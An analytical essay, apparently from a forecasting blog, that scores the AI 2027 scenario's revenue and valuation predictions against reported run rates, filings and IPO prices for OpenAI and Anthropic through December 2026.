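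Business Today (2026) gave a different explanation, in which investors made the error. They knew from August that the run rate was about $40 billion, then heard that it had grown by 70%, and applied that growth to get $68 billion. That would be wrong because the 70% covered growth since the start of July, much of which the August figure already included. On this account OpenAI never claimed $70 billion, whereas Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated a figure near that to investors. Both explanations produce roughly the reported number, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which is correct.

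The $50 billion is easier to confirm. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, a pace of about $27 billion a year, and its run rate at the end of June would have been slightly higher, at about $28 billion. OpenAI told investors that the run rate then grew 77% in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data*. That growth would bring it to about $50 billion, so the figure is consistent with the revenue OpenAI books.

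The two figures are on either side of the $55 billion run rate that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain for the end of the year. Mixing methods can also distort the comparison between companies. On September 30, Anthropic led OpenAI by about $71 billion to $68 billion in gross terms and roughly $59 billion to $50 billion in net terms. Most headlines compared Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one, which makes the lead look like $21 billion.

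### How companies calculate run rate

Anthropic defines run-rate revenue in its prospectus as the usage fees of the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Willison (2026) had quoted the same definition from a leak to Reuters Breakingviews in May. OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder. Many startups multiply a month's sales by 12, which is slightly worse for sales that build up day by day, because it turns a 31-day month into 372 days of sales and a 28-day February into 336. Thirteen 28-day periods always total 364 days, and each period contains exactly four weekends.

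Subscriptions are fairly safe to extrapolate because most people who pay for one month also pay for the next. Usage fees can stop at any time, and they made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). A single $500 million job would add that amount to the year's revenue but would raise the run rate by $6.5 billion for four weeks.

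Anthropic's growth has varied widely. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its revenue rose 88% in February 2026 and only 4% in September, The Irish Times reported. Anthropic notes in its filing that sales can be seasonal, though seasonality is more typical of mature businesses than of a company growing this fast. Growth picked up again in October, when the run rate rose 14%, from about $71 billion to $81 billion. Using October 31 instead of September 30 as the cutoff therefore raises the revenue figure by about $10 billion.

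Some of the revenue may also not last because Anthropic might choose to turn away customers who break its terms of service. It estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from these customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). They probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. If their share was the same in October, the run rate includes $4 billion to $6 billion a year from them.

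Multiplying the latest quarter's booked revenue by four gives a simple check on a run rate. For Anthropic's third quarter this comes to $68 billion, slightly below its $71 billion run rate, as expected for a company that grew during the quarter. A run rate far above this figure needs an explanation, such as very fast growth, an unusual month or a different accounting method.

### Filings, company statements and leaks

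Anthropic's $4.59 billion for 2025 is the firmest revenue figure from either company, because a US prospectus must contain audited accounts for full years. Accounts for the latest quarters can be unaudited. Anthropic warned on the first page of its October filing that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and it filled in the third-quarter figures a week later. The same filing gives a run rate, which accounting rules don't define. The National Law Review pointed out that investors would be comparing accounts that end in September with a run rate from the end of October.

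Companies' public statements are usually vaguer than leaked figures. Friar's "more than $20 billion" for OpenAI was only a minimum and didn't show how OpenAI treated partner sales. The leaked figure for the same date was $21.4 billion, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. Both can be true, but the leak is more useful for scoring because it is specific.

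Albergotti warned that leaked figures hardly ever match what companies file when they go public. Leaked figures for Anthropic's ordinary revenue have been more accurate than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported a projection of $4.7 billion for 2025, which was only about 2% too high. Press reports such as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and Anthropic later filed $16.96 billion. Leaked projections for later years have been less accurate. The document with the $4.7 billion projection also projected $15.2 billion for 2026, less than half of what Anthropic booked by September.

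The leaked figure that proved badly wrong, OpenAI's $70 billion, was a run rate. A leaked run rate comes without its definition, so even an honest source can mislead. Sources may also have a motive to exaggerate. In early October, OpenAI was negotiating a new funding round at a possible valuation of $1.4 trillion, and a figure level with Anthropic's would have helped.

### A checklist for scoring revenue

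1. Write down the forecast's unit and end date before looking up any outcome.
2. If the units differ, convert the forecast rather than the outcome, and treat the result as an estimate.
3. Put every company on the same accounting basis. Use net revenue for the main score and report gross revenue beside it.
4. Check each run rate against four times the latest quarter's revenue.
5. Prefer audited accounts, then other figures in a filing, then company statements, then leaks. Don't rely on a leaked run rate unless its definition is known.
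6. If a reasonable change in any of these choices would reverse the result, give both results.

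## Scoring the revenue forecasts

The pace multiplier compares how quickly revenue grew, not dollar amounts. It is the time OpenBrain needed to reach a certain revenue in the scenario, divided by the time a real company needed to reach the same revenue. If OpenBrain took eight months and the real company took ten, the multiplier is 0.8.

For revenue that grows by a steady percentage, a shortcut gives the same answer from three figures:

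pace multiplier = ln(actual / start) / ln(predicted / start)

The start is the real revenue when the forecast came out, and the other two values are the real and forecast revenue on the date of the check. The logarithms convert growth into time. A company whose revenue triples every year needs one year to grow threefold and two years to grow ninefold, so ninefold growth counts as twice as much progress. The result can differ a lot from the percentage of forecast revenue reached. If a company starts at $8 billion and reaches $12 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, it has two-thirds of the predicted revenue but has grown at half the predicted pace.

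### The result for 2025

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI had the highest revenue of the AI companies. FutureSearch (2025) put its run rate at about $8 billion that March. By the end of the year it was about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion that *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives for OpenBrain. The formula gives a multiplier of 1.13, so OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than OpenBrain's.

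The AI Futures Project's own score for revenue was almost the same. Lifland, commenting on an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, wrote that revenue and valuation had an average score of 80% and that valuation alone had scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. The essay had given 80% as the figure for revenue alone. A year-end run rate of $20.5 billion instead of $20 billion would be enough to explain the gap between 1.16 and 1.13.

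The choice of starting figure makes little difference. Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue* (2025) gives run rates of about $5.5 billion for 2024 and $10 billion for June 2025. Starting from those figures gives multipliers of 1.09 and 1.18. A starting figure of $8 billion and the leaked year-end figure of $21.4 billion raise the score to 1.21.

OpenAI did slightly worse on calendar-year sales. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) reports that the company expected $13 billion in revenue in 2025, and Dean had forecast $14 billion. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion that year, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, which is consistent with $13 billion. Measured from OpenAI's $4 billion in 2024, the multiplier is 0.94.

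Dean's $14 billion was a harder target than the $18 billion run rate, though. A company whose run rate grew steadily from $5.5 billion to $18 billion during 2025 would have booked only about $10.5 billion in sales. OpenAI beat the $10.5 billion partly because its run rate, according to Finance News Network, excludes licensing revenue from Microsoft and one-off deals, which count as sales. On either measure, the 2025 forecast for OpenBrain was about right for OpenAI.

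### The path through 2026

OpenBrain's run rate has to grow by 9.8% a month to get from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion at the end of 2026. That growth would put it at about $35 billion at the end of July and $50 billion at the end of November. The table compares this path with the run rates that Anthropic and OpenAI announced or that journalists reported. Anthropic's figures are gross, and OpenAI's are net except perhaps the one for August.

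| Date | OpenBrain's path | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $22 billion | $25 billion | $14 billion |
| Early April | $24 billion | – | Over $30 billion |
| May | $29 billion | – | $47 billion |
| End of June | $31 billion | About $28 billion | – |
| End of July | $35 billion | – | $65 billion |
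| Mid-August | $36 billion | $40 billion | – |
| End of September | $42 billion | About $50 billion | About $71 billion |
| End of October | $46 billion | – | $81 billion |
| End of November | $50 billion | About $50 billion | – |

OpenAI's revenue started the year ahead of OpenBrain's but barely grew between February and June. In April, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its targets for users and revenue. By the end of June its revenue was behind OpenBrain's, with a multiplier of about 0.9. Its run rate then grew by 70% or more in three months, and enterprise revenue doubled to become the larger part of its business, according to FutureSearch. Sales were about $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $6.7 billion in the second, and the multiplier was 1.11 at the end of September.

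The August figure is the least certain in the table. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) took the $40 billion from a message OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman sent to staff. But the Financial Times later reported that the $40 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's accounting, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. If so, the net figure was probably closer to $30 billion, which would put OpenAI behind OpenBrain in August instead of ahead. It seems odd that an adjustment made for investors would turn up in a message to staff, so the question is still open. This uncertainty doesn't affect the scores for September or later.

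Anthropic started at half of OpenBrain's revenue and overtook it in about three months. Its run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $14 billion in February and over $19 billion in early March, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic announced in April that it had passed $30 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported $47 billion for May. The newest figure is $81 billion, which Ehsan found in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus (*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

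Anthropic's quarterly accounts, which do not rely on run rates, confirm this growth. The company booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, so sales grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue grows by about 32% a quarter, so Anthropic was growing faster than OpenBrain even in the third quarter.

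*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that the acceleration happened because coding agents became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. It compares this with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in one year and only threefold in the next. If the comparison holds, Anthropic's growth could also slow quickly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project expected a milder slowdown. Its median estimate of the leading company's current growth was 5 to 7 times a year, although Anthropic had been growing about tenfold. Anthropic's growth has already fallen slightly below that range, to an annualized 4.6 times in the third quarter and 4.9 times in October, when its run rate rose 14%.

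### OpenAI's stall in October and November

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. One person told The Wall Street Journal that this was nearly 20% below the company's own fourth-quarter outlook (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, republished by Hindustan Times, 2026). NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* calculates that the target was around $62 billion.

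The target is consistent with what OpenAI had told investors. In October it expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of bearish market commentary. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have put it at about $63 billion by the end of November. To meet the goal now, OpenAI would have to grow 40% in one month.

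The people who spoke to the Journal mostly blamed GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, but customers liked the next model less, and neither consumers nor businesses raised their spending as much as OpenAI had expected.

Customers also seem to have moved to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker describes a Journal chart of business spending on the two companies, based on data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many AI models. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after the GPT-6 launch, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the data probably overstates how fast the average business switches. But Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, so a general fall in demand for AI is unlikely to explain that month.

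Part of the stall may have occurred because run rates extrapolate recent usage over a year. If many customers tried GPT-6 heavily in September and then used it less, OpenAI might have needed real growth in October just to stay at $50 billion. OpenAI had also been cutting prices since June, so customers would have had to use the models more to bring in the same revenue.

OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company was in "the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, and pointed to advertising in ChatGPT and to cybersecurity. Advertising revenue recently reached $3 billion a year, about 6% of OpenAI's run rate.

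The stall ended OpenAI's lead over the scenario, with its multiplier falling from 1.11 at the end of September to 1.00 at the end of November. If the run rate is still $50 billion at the end of December, the multiplier will be 0.95, whereas reaching $70 billion would have made it 1.13.

### Which company to score

The choice of company affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The table compares three choices at the end of October, the last date with figures for both companies, and assumes that OpenAI was at $50 billion then. The net figures for Anthropic subtract an estimated sixth for its cloud partners' fees, based on the first half of the year.

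| Revenue counted | Actual run rate | Forecast | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | $50 billion | $46 billion | 1.05 |
| Leading company (Anthropic), net | $68 billion | $46 billion | 1.22 |
| Leading company (Anthropic), gross | $81 billion | $46 billion | 1.33 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, net | $118 billion | $57 billion | 1.41 |

The leading company is the right choice for the main score because the team defined OpenBrain as roughly whichever company earns the most. OpenAI led until about March 2026, and Anthropic has led since. Anthropic passed the $55 billion forecast for the end of 2026 early, in June or July on gross revenue and in about August on net revenue.

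This scoring is generous. The scenario has one company roughly tripling its revenue each year, and no real company did that in 2026. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months and OpenAI's grew 2.5 times in eleven. OpenAI's revenue roughly followed OpenBrain's path, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI from far behind.

Comparing the forecast with OpenAI alone is the stricter test, and a fair one, because Dean based the forecast on OpenAI's sales. Measured from March 2025, OpenAI is on schedule. Measured from the end of 2025, the multiplier for the end of November is only about 0.9, because OpenAI began 2026 ahead of OpenBrain and has since lost that lead.

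OpenBrain is only one company, so the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic needs its own forecast. Their combined run rate was about $10 billion in March 2025. If it had grown as fast as OpenBrain's, it would have reached $57 billion by the end of October 2026, less than half of their actual revenue. You and Bye prefer the combined figure because Anthropic has grown partly by catching up with OpenAI. By their count, which mixes gross and net revenue, the two companies grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and took about four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates are too rough for precise growth rates.

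The combined revenue figure is the best guide to how much customers will pay for AI. The leading company's revenue is more relevant to the scenario, because OpenBrain pays for most of its chips with its own sales.

Revenue is also doing better against the scenario than most of the other things it predicted. In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace overall. Its February grading had put this at about 65%, but used data only through December 31, 2025, just before Anthropic's sales took off. By the spring, Lifland said revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been in the February grading.

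### Sales for the whole of 2026

Neither company has finished its financial year, so scoring the dashboard's forecast of $35 billion and Dean's of $45 billion requires estimating revenue for the final quarter. If Anthropic's sales stay at October's pace through December, it will add about $20 billion to the $33.24 billion it had booked by the end of September and finish the year at around $53 billion.

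OpenAI expects roughly $35 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. The figure looks plausible even without further growth. Sales at a pace of $50 billion a year would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, and OpenAI made $16.7 billion in sales in the second and third quarters combined. To reach $35 billion, it would have needed nearly $6 billion in the first quarter, which fits a run rate that rose from $20 billion to $25 billion around that time.

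| Company | Estimated sales in 2026 | Against $35 billion | Against $45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $35 billion | Level | $10 billion short |
| Anthropic, net | Just under $45 billion | About $10 billion above | Level |
| Anthropic, gross | $53 billion | $18 billion above | $8 billion above |
| Both, net | About $80 billion | Far above | Far above |

The dashboard's forecast was therefore too low if judged against the leading company, but almost exactly right for OpenAI. Anthropic's gross sales for the year passed $35 billion in the second week of October.

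Dean's $45 billion forecast is harder to score. Anthropic's gross sales probably passed that figure in late November. Its net sales for the year will be so close to $45 billion that a small change in December could decide the result. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that usage can swing during holidays and that growth will slow, possibly sharply. The estimate of partner fees matters even more. If the fees are 14% of Anthropic's sales instead of a sixth, its net sales for the year will be about $46 billion.

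Traders on the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* put the chance that OpenBrain's real counterpart would reach $45 billion in revenue at 70%. The question doesn't specify gross or net revenue, so the market could resolve to yes on Anthropic's reported sales even if they fall just short of $45 billion after subtracting the cloud companies' share.

### Aschenbrenner's $100 billion

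No company reached the $100 billion run rate from AI that Aschenbrenner had forecast for the middle of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was between $47 billion and $65 billion at the end of June, and OpenAI's was about $28 billion. Google and Microsoft, the kind of company he had in mind, can't have been much closer. The research group Exponential View estimated that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of around $175 billion in June, according to You and Bye. Subtracting OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates leaves at most about $100 billion for all the other companies combined.

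Two looser readings make the forecast look better than it was. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help score AI predictions, words the forecast as "major tech companies" reaching $100 billion. If that means all of them combined, the industry had passed the mark by June. The site also cites Azure's $75 billion in yearly sales and Google Cloud's $70 billion run rate, but those totals include ordinary cloud services.

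Aschenbrenner's trend has been more accurate than his date. Doubling every six months from OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024, as he projected, would have brought the leading company to about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, which is what Anthropic reported. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI had fallen behind the trend, with $13 billion in August 2025 instead of $16 billion and $25 billion in February 2026 instead of $32 billion, before Anthropic caught up with the trend in about May. His date was too early mainly because he assumed that OpenAI would reach $10 billion in early 2025, when it was at about $6 billion to $8 billion.

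The same trend reaches $100 billion at the end of December 2026. Anthropic would need to grow by 11% a month in November and December to get there, slightly less than its 14% growth in October. To have $100 billion left after its partners' fees, it would need gross revenue of about $120 billion, or growth of more than 20% a month. Aschenbrenner will therefore almost certainly miss on net revenue, even with the extra six months, but the result on gross revenue is still open.

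## Scoring the valuation forecasts

Unlike its revenue forecasts, the valuation forecasts in *AI 2027* were far too high from the start. *AI 2027* values OpenBrain at $500 billion in June 2025, $1 trillion at the end of that year and $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. OpenAI did not reach $500 billion until October 2025. Valuations need no unit conversion, but until November 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic traded on a stock exchange, so their valuations came from private deals that were often months apart.

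### How a private valuation arises

A private company's valuation is the price of each newly sold share multiplied by the company's total number of shares. In February 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a "pre-money" valuation of $730 billion, which excludes the new cash. Investors eventually put in $122 billion, which made the "post-money" valuation $852 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The $852 billion figure applies the price investors paid for about 14% of the company to all of its shares.

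The new shares often carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists Anthropic's new shares with a liquidation preference, which entitles their holders to get their money back first if the company is sold. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 10% of a company on those terms, valuing it at $100 billion. If a buyer then acquires the company for $20 billion, the investors collect $10 billion instead of $2 billion. Because the investors paid partly for this protection, multiplying their share price by the total number of shares overstates what the ordinary shares are worth.

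A private company's valuation also stays fixed until its next deal, even if the business changes. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Caproasia reported that by April Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion and venture capital firms were offering to invest at $800 billion. Drecksler's *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares* (2026) noted that employees were still selling shares at February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion. They sold fewer than investors wanted to buy, perhaps because they thought the price was out of date. In May the valuation rose to $965 billion.

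In *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calls private valuations "administered prices" because the company never has to find enough buyers at that price to fill a public offering. In June, OpenAI's advisers reportedly told it that it could list in 2026 for less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027. OpenAI decided to wait, and Rolfes concluded that public investors would probably have paid no more than the $852 billion valuation of the last private round. That may have been true in June, but OpenAI's run rate had roughly doubled by November, when private investors paid considerably more.

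### The record up to December 2026

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. In September it began seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). AI shares then fell sharply, and OpenAI cut the amount it sought to between $15 billion and $20 billion. On November 6 it received the first $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody invested at $1.4 trillion, so forecasts shouldn't be scored against that figure.

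Comparing a new forecast with an old valuation can also make the forecast look bolder than it is. FutureSearch expects OpenAI to be worth $1.34 trillion 90 days after listing, which it calls about 57% above the private price. The private price it uses is March's $852 billion, but the forecast is only 7% above what investors paid in November.

Anthropic started from a lower valuation. Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, and its valuation had grown more than fivefold by May 2026. It changed rapidly in the weeks around the company's listing. Saini and Wang (2026) reported that investors' estimates fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week in late October, after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances at an event for investors. In early November, potential buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according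 to a Bloomberg report relayed by Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026).

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. On November 19, its first day on the Nasdaq, the shares opened at $111.50, a valuation of about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. They first closed below $83 on their fourth day of trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributed the slide mainly to a wider selloff in technology shares, though some investors blamed how the company and its bankers had allocated the shares. The price fell to a low of $73.85 on November 25.

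It then rose by about 70%, to a record close of $126 on December 4, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Some of the reasons involved AI, including Anthropic's research on the mathematics behind encryption. But the shares also jumped 16% on November 30, when Anthropic joined MSCI's world share indexes. Funds that track an index have to buy its members at any price, so their purchases are weak evidence of what Anthropic is worth.

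Reports of these values use two share counts. The $2 trillion figure from the debut includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, about 18 billion shares in total. The $1.66 trillion that *Anthropic Aktie* gives for December 4 includes only about 13 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gave both values for the same share price, $1.6 trillion with the extra shares and $1.2 trillion without them. On December 4 the shares were 13% above their opening price, although comparing the $2 trillion with the $1.66 trillion would suggest that they had fallen. Private rounds normally count options too, so the larger count is a better match for the earlier valuations, and it puts Anthropic at about $2.3 trillion on December 4.

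### The valuation score

The table calculates the pace multiplier with the same shortcut as the revenue scores, starting from OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in April 2025. It assumes that OpenBrain's valuation grows at a steady percentage rate during 2026, and it compares OpenBrain with whichever AI company had the highest valuation on each date. Anthropic's values after its listing use the larger share count.

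| Date | Leading company | Its valuation | OpenBrain's path | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | $1 trillion | 0.42 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.73 |
| Late May | Anthropic | $965 billion | $1.45 trillion | 0.74 |
| November 6 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 0.72 |
| November 19, opening | Anthropic | $2 trillion | $2.25 trillion | 0.94 |
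| November 19, close | Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $2.25 trillion | 0.88 |
| November 25, low | Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 0.73 |
| December 4, close | Anthropic | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 0.99 |

The 2025 forecast was clearly too high. OpenAI reached $500 billion four months late and ended the year at half of OpenBrain's valuation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, also called valuation "well behind pace". The project's score of 44% is close to the 0.42 here.

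Anthropic's valuation was about three months behind OpenBrain's at the close on listing day and less than two weeks behind on December 4. Its shares would have to rise another 10%, to about $139, for the company to be worth $2.5 trillion by the end of the year. They could easily fall instead, since more insiders can sell from December 15.

The score for any single day is unreliable, though, because Anthropic's valuation rose 70% in seven trading days, as much as OpenBrain's grows in seven months of 2026. The score also depends on the share count, and using the smaller count lowers the December 4 score to 0.83. A fair summary is that the scenario moved about twice as fast as reality in 2025, and that reality had caught up with most or all of its path by early December 2026.

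Including SpaceX would change the result. It merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and its value rose from $800 billion in 2025 to $1.25 trillion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It listed in June and ended its first day at $2.1 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion for OpenBrain at that time. But *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that SpaceX was already running a successful launch business. Rolfes valued the xAI part at only $250 billion, less than OpenAI was worth in April 2025. Dean counts only the AI revenue of a larger company. Applying the same rule to valuations excludes most of SpaceX, and most of Microsoft and Alphabet, which were worth trillions before the AI boom had much effect on their sales.

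### The price of a dollar of revenue

Dividing a company's valuation by its run rate shows how much investors pay for each dollar of annual sales. They usually pay more when they expect faster growth or higher profits.

| Company and date | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring 2025 | $300 billion | $8 billion | 38 |
| OpenBrain, end of 2025 | $1 trillion | $18 billion | 56 |
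| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $500 billion | $20 billion | 25 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, December 4, 2026 | $2.3 trillion | $81 billion (October) | 28 |
| OpenBrain, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | $55 billion | 45 |

The ratio depends on the date of the run rate. Anthropic's opening price on listing day valued it at about 31 times its July run rate and 25 times its October run rate. News reports at the time often gave "about 40 times" because they used its sales over the previous 12 months.

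In the scenario, investors pay 56 times revenue at the end of 2025, up from the actual multiple of 38 that spring. The actual multiple fell to 25 by the end of the year, so the valuation forecast was twice the real figure even though the 2025 revenue forecast was about right. Anthropic's valuation was close to OpenBrain's in December because Anthropic had around 60% more revenue and investors paid about 40% less for each dollar of it.

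The lower price may mean that investors doubt the explosive growth that comes next in the scenario, which makes OpenBrain worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Investors who expected that would presumably pay more than 28 times revenue now. Interest rates also matter, because future profits are worth less today when safe bonds pay more. In November the ten-year US government bond yielded about 5%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*.

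OpenAI's ratio in the spring was also much higher than Anthropic's, at 34 versus 21. Rolfes attributed most of the difference to accounting, since Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net. He based this on subtracting 30% from Anthropic's revenue, but its partners' fees later turned out to be only about a sixth of revenue. With the smaller deduction, Anthropic's ratio rises to about 25 and most of the gap remains. Counting OpenAI's revenue gross instead would lower its ratio to about 26 and close more than half of the gap. Either way, investors were paying more per dollar of OpenAI's revenue.

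### The money raised and who provided it

A high valuation helps an AI company mainly by letting it sell a smaller stake to pay for compute. At a $2 trillion valuation, selling 5% of the company raises $100 billion, which is two and a half times OpenBrain's total compute bill for 2026.

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing. Its banks then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion, and roughly $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). A private share sale at the same time raised another $26 billion. Excluding that sale, the listing and Anthropic's private rounds in February and May raised more than $180 billion in 2026. OpenAI's $122 billion round was larger than any of these deals.

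Much of the private money came from companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers. Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion to OpenAI's round, about two-thirds of the total. Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed in April to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $30 billion depending on milestones. Nvidia and Microsoft joined Anthropic's February round. In May, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion* reported that $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised came from earlier commitments by hyperscalers. By August, Nvidia held $99 billion in equity investments, according to The Information.

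The AI companies then spend much of their money with the same suppliers. Microsoft is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Rolfes puts the payments at $17.2 billion, more than the $13.1 billion OpenAI earned from all its customers. Anthropic has committed to buy even more from its suppliers, about $895 billion.

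### Do suppliers inflate the valuations?

A supplier has a reason to pay more for shares than an outside investor would. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets its cash back and has given up only the cost of making the chips.

Critics also describe an accounting feedback loop. When an AI company sells shares at a higher price, its earlier investors mark up the shares they already own and report the increase as profit. Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). DSHR's Blog (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia had booked $69.2 billion in gains outside their ordinary business in the first quarter, and argued that the bubble "is feeding upon itself" because higher profits raise the investors' own share prices. If OpenAI sold shares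 at a lower price than before, the same rules would turn its investors' gains into losses.

PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic would be worth roughly $180 billion to $290 billion, or 70% to 81% less than $965 billion, if it kept less than 35% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. The bottom of that range is about the valuation at which investors bought shares in September 2025, when Anthropic's revenue run rate was a small fraction of today's.

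Anthropic's listing is the best evidence against the critics. Investors, who unlike the suppliers had no chips to sell, asked for seven times as many shares as were on sale. Even at its lowest price in November, Anthropic was worth over a third more than in the May round, so the suppliers don't seem to have pushed May's price above what the public would pay. Prices have also generally fallen relative to revenue since 2025, whereas in a bubble one would expect them to rise faster than revenue.

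Anthropic's listing only partly tests its valuation, because the company sold just 6% of its shares and some of the demand since then has come from index funds. Public investors could also be caught up in the same boom. The evidence for OpenAI's valuation is weaker, because suppliers provided most of the money in its March round and its shares have never traded publicly. Its November investors, who included Coatue and T. Rowe Price, neither of them a supplier, paid 47% more than the March price. But the round was smaller and the price lower than OpenAI wanted.

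If supplier money inflated the private prices, the table's pace multipliers up to November 6 are too high. That inflation would affect the later multipliers much less, because public investors set the prices behind them.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue of $16.3 billion. Saini and Wang explain that the loss came largely from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into Anthropic shares, rather than from spending.

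Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion and can later exchange the loan for 5% of its shares. At a $200 billion valuation, those shares are worth $10 billion, the same as the loan. If the valuation rises to $1 trillion, they are worth $50 billion. The company records the $40 billion increase in what it owes as a loss, although it has paid no cash. Once the investor converts the loan into shares, the debt disappears and the company stops recording these losses. Existing shareholders bear the real cost, because they own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

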